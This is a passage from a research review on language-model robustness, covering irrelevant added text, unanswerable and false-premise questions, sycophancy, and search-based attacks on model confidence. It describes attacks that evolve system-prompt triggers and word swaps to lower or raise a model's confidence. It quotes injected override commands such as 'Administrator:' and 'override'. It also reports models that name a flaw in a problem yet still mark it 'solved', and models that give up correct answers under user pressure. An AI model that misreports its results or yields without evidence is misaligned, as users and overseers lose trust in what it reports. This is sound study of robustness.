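A user also can't calculate this kind of uncertainty, because it depends on knowing the right answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero on it, just like one that is always right.

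The amount and type of added text mattered too. Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to change some answers. For gpt-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while for gpt-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Longer contexts affected different questions than shorter ones did. For gpt-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with the changes after 10,000.

Random tokens, web pages and earlier questions with answers also caused instability. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary use, where conversations rarely start with pages of random letters. The earlier questions and answers caused the most instability, probably because they looked most like the task.

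### More reasoning, more training

Raising gpt-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both measures, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation any further. At high effort, the calculation errors had mostly gone, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%.

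In Brittlebench, step-by-step reasoning removed only about a seventh of Claude's loss from typing errors and similar noise. The two studies used different models and measures, but another plausible reason for the difference is that typing errors damage the question the model has to reason about, whereas pseudo-words leave it intact.

Post-training had the opposite effect in two open models tested on MMLU with 1,000 tokens of context. Worst-tail degradation rose from 13.7% in the base model to 21.3% in the post-trained version for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 24.5% to 40.7% for Gemma 4 12B.

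These tests measured the probability the model gave to the correct option instead of counting right answers. Post-training tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1, as the work on preference training showed, and more extreme probabilities move further when the preferred answer changes. The increase could therefore reflect more extreme probabilities as well as more frequent changes of answer.

### Correctness and confidence together

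Zhang and colleagues measured correctness, so their results don't show how many of the new errors were confident. One printed example looks like a confident error. When asked who came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, gpt-5.4 correctly named Liverpool. With the pseudo-words added, it named Napoli and said Liverpool had finished third, without any sign of doubt. But the team didn't ask the model for a numerical confidence rating, and assertive wording alone doesn't show how confident it was.

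Sánchez's test with folders of financial documents did record both, but the models also had to find the right documents, so irrelevant text was not the only difficulty.

The design with pseudo-words avoids that problem, and its 20 runs per condition are enough to estimate confidence from how often the answers agree. This confidence can differ even when accuracy is the same. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly falls from 90% to 30%. If the other 70% of its answers all name Napoli, that wrong answer gets a confidence of 0.7. If they are split equally among seven teams, each team gets 0.1 and the right answer still leads with 0.3.

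## False premises, missing information and misleading claims

Some edits remove a fact that a question needs, or add one that can't be true. The model should then point out the problem instead of answering, whereas it should still answer after a paraphrase or an added irrelevant sentence. Here is an invented school problem in three versions.

| Version | Question | Correct response | Likely error |
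|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | A baker bakes 24 rolls and sells 15 of them at \$2 each. How much money does she take? | \$30 | |
| Quantity missing | A baker bakes 24 rolls and sells some of them at \$2 each. How much money does she take? | Ask how many she sold | \$48, by assuming she sold them all |
| Impossible | A baker bakes 24 rolls and sells 30 of them at \$2 each. How much money does she take? | Point out that she can't sell 30 of 24 rolls | \$60 |

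The impossible version differs from the intact one by a single number, a smaller change than most paraphrases make. A model trained only to keep its answer steady under small edits would fail on it, possibly with high confidence. Since 30 × 2 is 60, the token probability of "60" can be high, and ten out of ten samples may agree on it. Both measures then reflect how sure the model is of the multiplication, and are little help in judging whether the baker's sales are possible.

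### Earlier tests and AbstentionBench

In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, a version of the reading test SQuAD that includes questions with no answer. In 2023, Hu and colleagues released FalseQA, a set of questions built on false premises. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines both with 18 other datasets, for more than 35,000 questions in total.

Their questions call for abstention for six reasons: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since training, it depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. For example, a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram omits the dog's weight. For three of the mathematics and science datasets, the team made unanswerable versions by deleting everything before the final question. In the baker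 problem, that would leave only "How much money does she take?"

The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem counted as abstaining. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on the medical dataset MediQ. Model size made almost no difference to recall among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

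Training for reasoning made two open models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, worse at abstaining than the instruction-tuned models they came from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning training had targeted. Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and fell on another.

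Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the reward is the cause, because rewarding correct answers pushes a model to always give one. Tests of Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published version for each stage of post-training, support this. Abstention mostly improved when the models learned from example answers and preferences, then declined after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

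The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but answer anyway. If so, at least some of these errors occur because the model answers despite its doubt, and a user who sees only the final answer can't tell that there was any.

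A Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time, but the labeled replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models. The evidence about reasoning comes mainly from a few open models, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results across different levels of reasoning effort. An instruction to abstain that listed the situations calling for it helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

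### Seven kinds of change on one scale

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied seven families of changes to the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Six preserve the answer, and the seventh makes the question unanswerable. A language model generated 5,673 altered versions, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks.

Each family has five levels of severity. For most families, the level depends on how much of the text changed. If $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ the combined length of the two texts, the magnitude of the change in test $i$ is $m_i = 1 - 2M/T$. Stability is the average correctness $s_i$, weighted by that magnitude:

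$$\text{stability} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Suppose a model answers correctly after an edit of magnitude 0.1 but wrongly after one of magnitude 0.5. Its accuracy is 1/2, but its stability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. Xia and colleagues also use the term "stability", but their measure is based on the model's confidence rather than its answers.

The collapse point is the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. The table shows each model's stability, with the collapse point in brackets if there was one.

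| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing errors and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
| Format | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
| Longer context | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
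| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |
| Unanswerable question | 0.695 (3) | 0.662 (3) | 0.709 (3) | 0.768 (5) |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled every change of wording, format and context, but all four models failed badly when given conflicting instructions or unanswerable questions.

The collapse point is more lenient for weak models. The threshold is 0.78 for o4-mini and 0.58 for Phi-4-mini, so a score of 0.70 counts as a collapse for o4-mini but not for Phi-4-mini. On unanswerable questions, the collapse point also depends on the order of the five "levels", which is arbitrary because they are different types of question.

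| Level | Type of unanswerable question | Share that the models recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential information missing | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| 2 | Fabricated evidence | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| 3 | Value that nobody can know yet | 0.36 to 0.74 |
| 4 | Fabricated entity | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 5 | Impossible premise | 0.07 to 0.08 for three models, 0.47 for Phi-4-mini |

The difference between the first and last rows is very large, probably because a model can't complete the calculation when a number is missing but can when a number is impossible. The high scores for missing information may not extend beyond school arithmetic, given the results on MediQ.

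Oddly, Phi-4-mini did best on impossible premises, though it was the weakest model at arithmetic. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models to return a final number, and o4-mini and Gemini returned nothing else. But GPT-4o-mini wrote out its steps, as Phi-4-mini did, and still missed nearly every impossible premise. The prompt also didn't stop any of the models from objecting when information was missing.

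The conflicting instructions ranged from mild suggestions ("perhaps", "consider") to commands worded to sound authoritative ("Administrator:", "override"). Golsefid counted only the original answer as correct. This scoring is fair if the command represents text that someone else slipped into the prompt, but more debatable if the user wrote it, because a user who adds "ignore that and subtract instead" has arguably changed the task. The two stronger models' accuracy collapsed only at the highest level, where the commands were most explicit.

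The study covers only one kind of task. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, graded the replies to unanswerable questions, and no human checked a sample of its grades. The study didn't measure confidence, so an answer of "\$60" counts as an error regardless of the model's confidence. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Impossible problems and current models

The best current models do much better on impossible premises, at least in engineering. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of difficult mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other contained a value or claim that made it physically impossible. Two independent numerical methods confirmed each answer. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might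 be flawed.

GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Models that were better at solving sound problems were not always better at noticing flawed ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate sound problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 impossible problems and Opus 4.8 rejected only 7.

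The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems without noticing their flaws. It also rejected 14 of the 30 sound problems, always because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 missed 12 impossible problems between them. The model stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 it then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported "solved". In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push but not pull, and the calculation shows that the beam's left end rises by 3.49 mm. The sound version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the impossible version gives the reading as 2.84 mm downward. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge and marked the problem "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

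An engineer who read Fable's reply would see the warning, but a program that read only the status would treat the problem as solved, so the same reply can be a confident error for only one of them. In five of the 11 cases, the correction appeared only in the prose.

Yang and Wang later changed the status options to "solved" and "flawed", and asked the models to name the type of defect and give a reason. They still did not tell the models to look for flaws. They ran both prompts over the same two days.

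| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" | Sound problems solved, "cannot solve" | Sound problems solved, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

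The new options nearly eliminated missed flaws, but three models solved fewer sound problems. Sonnet 5.5 did not benefit overall, since the number of pairs in which it handled both versions correctly fell from 26 to 25.

Single measurements can be misleading. Opus 5 rejected 12 under the original options, but it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the same prompt. Either the model behind the service changed or its behaviour varies much more than those earlier runs suggested.

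Other recent models often accept false premises. Arena, a platform for comparing models, describes *BullshitBench v2*, a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real technical terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of them, compared with 48% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made several model families worse, as in AbstentionBench. However, Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges, and because every question is nonsense, the test can't show whether a model also objects to sensible questions.

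*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's device with both false-premise and answerable questions. The model answered 69% of 110 false-premise questions as if they were valid, but declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. On a separate set of factual questions, its confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of whether its answer was right.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) provides the best evidence about models' confidence on false premises. It used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of them with a false premise. P(True) barely separated the two groups, scoring 0.54 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Asking directly whether the premise was sound scored 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for a fifth. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and those with false premises 0.84, so a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted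 a typical question of either kind.

Xia and colleagues found that P(True) was better than the other methods they tested at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It may do badly here because it has the model judge its answer, when the fault is in the question.

### Wrong answers asserted by users and sources

A misleading claim doesn't change the question. If someone adds "My teacher says it's \$48" to the first version of the baker problem, the correct answer is still \$30. But the claim is evidence, so the model shouldn't ignore it as it would a remark about a restaurant car.

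Excessive deference to a user is usually called sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model changes its answer. In unsupported yielding, the model abandons a right answer because the user objects without giving new information. In rational updating, it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence.

Models can very often change their answers when a user challenges them without giving evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which the question "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. But how often models change their answers depends heavily on the form of the challenge. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that models' ranking by how they respond to a user who states an opinion barely predicts their ranking when the user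 disputes their answer.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models defer to users in particular or to claims in general. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions from MMLU-Pro that each model could answer correctly. They then added a claim supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible, and attributed the claim to various sources.

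The models adopted the wrong answer much more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. They were especially likely to adopt it when it came from a lookup tool. The models deferred to a source more often as its stated accuracy increased, and when the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, they usually chose the source's answer. But an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

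The team also told the models that only an independent grader would see their answer. The models followed the user's wrong claim about as often as when the user would see the answer. This is evidence against the idea that the models agree in order to please the user, although training on human approval may still have caused the behavior.

### When deferring is reasonable

Every claim in those main tests was false, so any deference lowered the model's accuracy. But a model can't determine beforehand that a textbook is wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore argue for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time.

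With two possible answers, Bayes' rule gives a precise standard. Let $p$ be the model's confidence in its answer A, and $a$ the accuracy of an adviser who says B. If the adviser's errors are unrelated to the model's, the confidence in A should become

$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{adviser says B}) = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)\,a}$$

Suppose a model is 80% confident that the answer is \$30, and the only alternative is \$48. If an adviser who is right 70% of the time says \$48, the model's confidence in \$30 should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer but be less sure. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the confidence should fall to 31%, and the model should switch. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information, so the confidence should stay at 80%. In general, the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is greater than the model's initial confidence.

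In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them advice attributed to a second language model with a stated accuracy. The researchers invented the second model, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy, which is rarely known for real claims. They used token probabilities, calibrated with temperature scaling, to measure the models' confidence before and after the advice.

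Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In some runs, the prompt replaced the model's first answer with "xx", so the model couldn't see what it had chosen. For those runs, the table shows how confident the model had to be at first to keep its answer at least half the time when the advice contradicted that answer.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence needed, by Bayes' rule | Confidence needed, Gemma 3 12B |
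|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most striking, because advice that is right half the time gives no information when there are two options. Some of these changes may be due to random sampling, since the model sometimes changed its answer without advice too. But sampling can't explain all of the excess, because contrary advice also moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. Supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far.

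After contrary advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low on average. Because there were only two options, its confidence in the adviser's answer must have been 0.30 too high on average. If the first answer was right, the advice therefore made the model more likely to be wrong and too confident in the wrong answer.

After contrary advice, the model changed 39% of its first answers when it could see them, compared with 85% when they were hidden. Seeing an answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 even without advice, which is also unjustified because a model's own earlier answer isn't new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in GPT-4o too. The test used simple factual choices and older models, and the advice came from another model rather than a user.

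### Confidence after an asserted answer

Whether a changed answer counts as a confident error also depends on the measure of confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared several measures in conversations with small open models, mostly on short factual questions. After each first answer, the user asked again, agreed with the answer, or disputed it and offered either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one.

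The confidence measures moved in different directions in the same conversations. For Qwen2.5-7B, verbal confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user had supplied the correct answer and accuracy was rising. Length-normalised token probability often rose at the same time. P(True) hardly changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer. When the model gave up a correct answer in response, P(True) fell by about 0.85 on average.

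This is direct evidence that a model's confidence can fall when its answer becomes wrong. Checking P(True) after the flip could have caught most of those errors, whereas relying on token probability might have missed them. Earlier work that Tran cites found that token probability can rise when persuasion turns a right answer into a wrong one. The P(True) result comes from one model and 200 questions, so it may not apply to larger models.

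Pushback without an alternative answer rarely corrected errors. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when the user asked again, asking further corrected two and starting a new conversation corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. The same tendency to adopt a stated answer also leads the model to accept wrong ones.

That makes it hard to reduce sycophancy without losing useful corrections. When Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had first answered wrongly, along with claims that supported the right answer, Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestions came from a more credible source, Opus 5 adopted them 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5's resistance to users, which makes it look far less sycophantic, therefore seems to be mostly a general reluctance to change its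 answer.

Prompts that discouraged models from deferring to the user also made them less willing to follow reliable sources, even though the prompts didn't mention any source other than the user. The two effects correlated at 0.87 in the commercial models.

The team then searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for the weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers and set 1,000 of them, about one in ten million, to zero. Sycophancy fell and general performance barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts, reference works and tools. A separate search for the weights behind deference to reliable sources, using data with no user claims, found about a third of the same 1,000 weights. Repeating the original search with different examples found 70% to 85% of them, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights but not all.

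## Attacks that search for harmful changes

Most of the changes described so far follow a fixed rule, such as doubling some spaces or adding a sentence about cats. An attacker can instead search for harmful changes by trying many on the same input, measuring how the model responds to each, and building on the most harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues used such a search to evolve images that digit classifiers labelled with near certainty, and Rajeev and colleagues used one in which GPT-4o rewrote a problem until DeepSeek V3 failed.

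### Objective, constraint and feedback

A search needs an objective that scores each candidate, a constraint that keeps the candidate close in meaning to the original, and feedback from the model. For an original input $x$, it looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x'} J(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sim}(x, x') \ge \tau$$

where $J$ is the objective, sim is a similarity score, and $\tau$ is the lowest similarity the attacker allows. The table gives three possible aims for the train question, which the model originally answered with "95" at 90% confidence. Here $c(x')$ is the confidence in whatever answer the model gives to $x'$.

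| Aim | Objective | Condition on the answer | Successful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a right answer | Lower the confidence in "95" until another answer replaces it | None | "75" at any confidence |
| Lower confidence in a right answer | Maximise $1 - c(x')$ | Must stay right | "95" at 40% |
| Raise confidence in a wrong answer | Maximise $c(x')$ | Must be wrong | "75" at 99% |

Only the last aim is directly a search for confident errors. Changing an answer may produce one by accident.

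The feedback an attacker gets depends on their access to the model. With full access to an image classifier, the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's confidence. Text doesn't change smoothly, since no word lies halfway between "leaves" and "departs", so attacks on text usually try one edit at a time and keep those that help. Many commercial models return only text, so the attacker learns little beyond whether the answer changed, unless the model also states its confidence.

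For text, the constraint is the weakest part. The attacks on language models described below measure similarity with a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that related sentences get similar lists. A sentence about a baker who sells 15 of 24 rolls would probably score as very similar to one about a baker who sells 30 of 24, although the second is impossible. A similarity threshold limits how far a search can move from the original text, but it doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same.

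### Damaging a classifier's confidence without changing its labels

Early attacks on confidence targeted classifiers. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) lowered image classifiers' confidence in correct predictions and raised it in incorrect ones, discarding any input change that altered the predicted label. Four invented predictions illustrate the effect.

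| Prediction | Right? | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 4 | No | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Accuracy is 75% before and after the attack, so someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. But a user with a confidence threshold of 0.8 accepts only the three right predictions before the attack and only the wrong one after it. AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

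Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of predictions that a user accepts, starting with the most confident, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. As the user accepts one, two, three and then all four predictions, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4 before the attack, and 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 after it. AURC is the average of these rates, so it rises from 0.06 to 0.52.

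The attack first computes, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the confidence. It then moves every pixel a small step in that direction if the prediction is wrong, or in the opposite direction if the prediction is right. If the step would change the label, the attack halves it and tries again, up to 15 times. The attacker doesn't need access to the target network's internals. In the main experiments, the team computed the directions on ten other networks and used the target only to get its labels.

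Under those conditions, the AURC of ResNet50, a standard image network, rose from 0.070 to 0.457 on 50,000 photographs, while its accuracy stayed at 76.01%. A random ranking would give an AURC of about 0.24, the network's overall error rate, so after the attack, ranking by confidence was much worse than ranking at random. The attack changed pixel values by only about 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ten substitute networks had the same architecture as the target, which probably helped the attack. On four other architectures, AURC after the attack was between 0.30 and 0.36.

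When the attacker had full access to another network, EfficientNet, changing each pixel by at most 0.005 was enough to make nearly all of its 20% most confident predictions wrong. Such small changes work because the attack partly succeeds whenever a wrong prediction ends up with higher confidence than a right one, and it doesn't have to change the category the network predicts for any image.

Averaging the outputs of several networks helped only a little. The attack raised the AURC of five averaged ResNet50 networks from 0.064 to 0.381 when the attacker's substitute networks had the same architecture, and to 0.291 when they had a different one.

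The attacker's main obstacle is that the method requires the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that predictions from another accurate model could replace them. They also point out that some attackers wouldn't care which predictions are correct. For example, someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every "approve" and lower it in every "reject".

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, extended the idea to four attacks that change a model's confidence but not its predicted labels. The first lowers confidence and the second raises it. The third, the maximum miscalibration attack, lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv did. The fourth sets a random confidence target for each input. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes the random attack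 as less damaging but harder to notice, because it leaves a more natural spread of confidence values.

Raising confidence on every prediction is cruder than reversing the ranking, but it is easier because the attacker needs only the predicted labels, not the true ones. If an attacker raised all four predictions in the table to 0.99, average confidence would be 24 points above accuracy, and the user would accept all four, including the wrong one. All of these attacks on classifiers let existing errors get past the user's check without adding new ones.

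### Stated confidence as a guide to wrong answers

In *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), Formento, Foo and Ng used a language model's stated confidence to find word substitutions that change its answer. Earlier attacks that used only the model's answer replaced many words at once until the answer changed, then restored as much of the original text as they could. With stated confidence, an attacker can start from the original text and check whether each substitution brings the model closer to a wrong answer.

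The attack prompts the model for several guesses at the answer, then for its confidence in each guess, on a five-point scale from "lowest" to "highest". It converts each rating into one to five points and calculates each answer's share of the total. For example, if the model guesses "yes" four times with high confidence (4 points each) and "no" twice with low confidence (2 points each), "yes" has 16 of the 20 points. Its score is roughly 0.8, although the exact formula also adds small constants.

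The search randomly chooses up to five words and tries synonyms for each. It keeps a synonym if it lowers the current answer's score, then moves on to the next word. An attack succeeds if the answer changes while the similarity score stays at or above 0.84.

The team tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on film-review sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AG-News) and yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA). The last two columns show the share of answers that were originally correct but that each attack made wrong. The last column uses whichever of three rival attacks did best. None of the three had access to the models' stated confidence.

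| Model | Test | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Right answers changed, with stated confidence | Right answers changed, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | AG-News | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 60.2% | 32.7% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | AG-News | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 26.4% |
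| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 31.0% |

Using stated confidence gave better results in all six cases, by 2 to 16 percentage points. It also took fewer queries, averaging 26 per successful attack on Llama's sentiment answers, compared with 83 and 171 for the two strongest competing methods.

The high success rates on StrategyQA are less impressive than they look, because the models scored only about 60% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Many of their right answers may have been little better than guesses, and so easy to change. The edits also made the text less natural. Successful attacks on Llama's sentiment answers raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is under a language model, from 70 to 111.

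Formento and colleagues expect such attacks to become stronger as models become better calibrated, because more accurate confidence scores guide the search better. They didn't test this by varying calibration, but the argument is plausible, since any score that helps users find doubtful answers also shows attackers which answers are easy to change.

### Searching for low stated confidence

In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), Zeng and colleagues attacked confidence derived from a language model's token probabilities. Obadinma and Zhu later targeted the stated confidence number instead, in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. Their search minimises that number while keeping similarity at 0.8 or higher.

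The experiments mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on 200 questions from each of MedMCQA (a medical exam set), TruthfulQA and StrategyQA. They asked for confidence in four ways: the model answered immediately, reasoned first, rated each step of its reasoning, or reasoned three times, with the results averaged.

Some searches remove each word in turn to see how much the stated confidence falls, then edit the most influential words first, using synonyms or small spelling changes. Others make random edits and keep the ones that lower the confidence. One of these swaps or deletes words as well as replacing them, so some of its edited questions probably no longer mean the same thing as the originals.

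Another attack searches for a string of 20 "trigger" words that lowers the model's confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that comes before a user's question. The search starts with 20 strings of words drawn at random from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. In each round, it keeps the four strings that lower average confidence the most, and combines and mutates strings to make new ones. With the team's settings, finding one trigger takes roughly 36,000 to 65,000 calls to the model. The attacker can then reuse the trigger without repeating the search.

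The table gives averages over the three sets of questions and four ways of asking. The first two rows combine both models.

| Change | Fall in stated confidence, points | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the question | 5.8 | 22.2% |
| Synonyms, swaps and deletions in the question | 7.6 | 42.0% |
| Searched trigger, Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 55.9% |
| Random words about confidence, Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 45.2% |
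| Searched trigger, GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 6.9% |
| Random words about confidence, GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 5.9% |

Obadinma and Zhu claim in their introduction that confidence fell by up to 30%. This figure comes from a single case, in which a trigger lowered Llama's average confidence by 29.5 points, the largest drop among 24 combinations of model, question set and way of asking. On GPT-3.5, the trigger did barely better than random words. In smaller tests on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, edits to the question lowered confidence by 4 to 7 points on average and changed 13% to 27% of right answers.

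A second kind of trigger consists of natural sentences, and the search for it starts from sentences GPT-4 wrote to indirectly encourage low confidence. These triggers lowered confidence by an average of 6.7 points for GPT-3.5 and 3.4 for Llama. Some of that drop may come from the model following a hint. Obadinma and Zhu found that plain instructions to be more or less confident caused very large shifts, so an attacker who can edit the system prompt has little need to search for triggers.

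### What "up to 100%" of answers means

Obadinma and Zhu also report that their attacks changed up to 100% of originally right answers. One case with that figure is Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA, where the model reasoned before answering and the attack added typing errors to the question. The percentages reported for this case are only consistent with the model originally getting 7 of the 200 questions right, so the 100% refers to those 7 answers.

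Seven right answers out of 200 is also strange for questions with four options, since guessing would give about 50. Going by the percentages, the same model got 126 right when it answered immediately. The prompt, or the software that extracted the answers, may therefore have failed here, as happened in Karmakar and Chatterjee's test.

Repeated attempts explain part of the other high rates. Each search, which can run for 25 rounds of typing errors, stops as soon as the answer changes, so the reported rate is the share of answers that changed after any of the edits tried. Three of the four ways of asking used temperature zero, so randomness in the output should have had little effect there, but each edit was still another chance for the answer to change.

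The fourth way used three samples at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose rerunning an unchanged question has a 10% chance of producing a different majority answer. The chance of at least one different majority answer in 25 independent runs is then $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or 93%, without any attack. To measure the effect of the edits, one would have to compare their results with those from the same number of runs on the unchanged question.

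Adding random words to the system prompt as a control changed 45% of Llama's correct answers, compared with 56% for the trigger found by search. Most of the changes therefore didn't require the search, but the search caused nearly all of the fall in confidence.

Wrong answers changed even more often than right ones. On StrategyQA, when Llama reasoned before answering, typing errors changed 47% of its right answers and all of its wrong ones. The questions are yes-or-no, so a changed wrong answer becomes right if the software can read it. If the software could read them all, the attack would have raised accuracy from 54% to about 75%. The rate of changed answers is therefore not a rate of new errors. The 75% figure also doesn't measure how well the model handles typing errors in general, because the search stopped at the first changed answer, whether it had become right or wrong.

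### Why the tested defences failed

Obadinma and Zhu tested four defences against the triggers made of natural sentences. All four come from work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Two of them try to break the attack by altering the prompt. One paraphrases it, and the other, SmoothLLM, runs the model on several randomly altered copies and combines the outputs.

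Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM both changed the confidence they were supposed to protect. On Llama-3-8B, paraphrasing altered the stated confidence for 34% to 92% of ordinary questions with no trigger, depending on the question set and the way of asking, and SmoothLLM altered it for 72% to 100%. Paraphrasing could also make an attack worse. The triggers alone lowered Llama's average confidence by at most 13.6 points, but in one case it fell by 34.5 points after paraphrasing.

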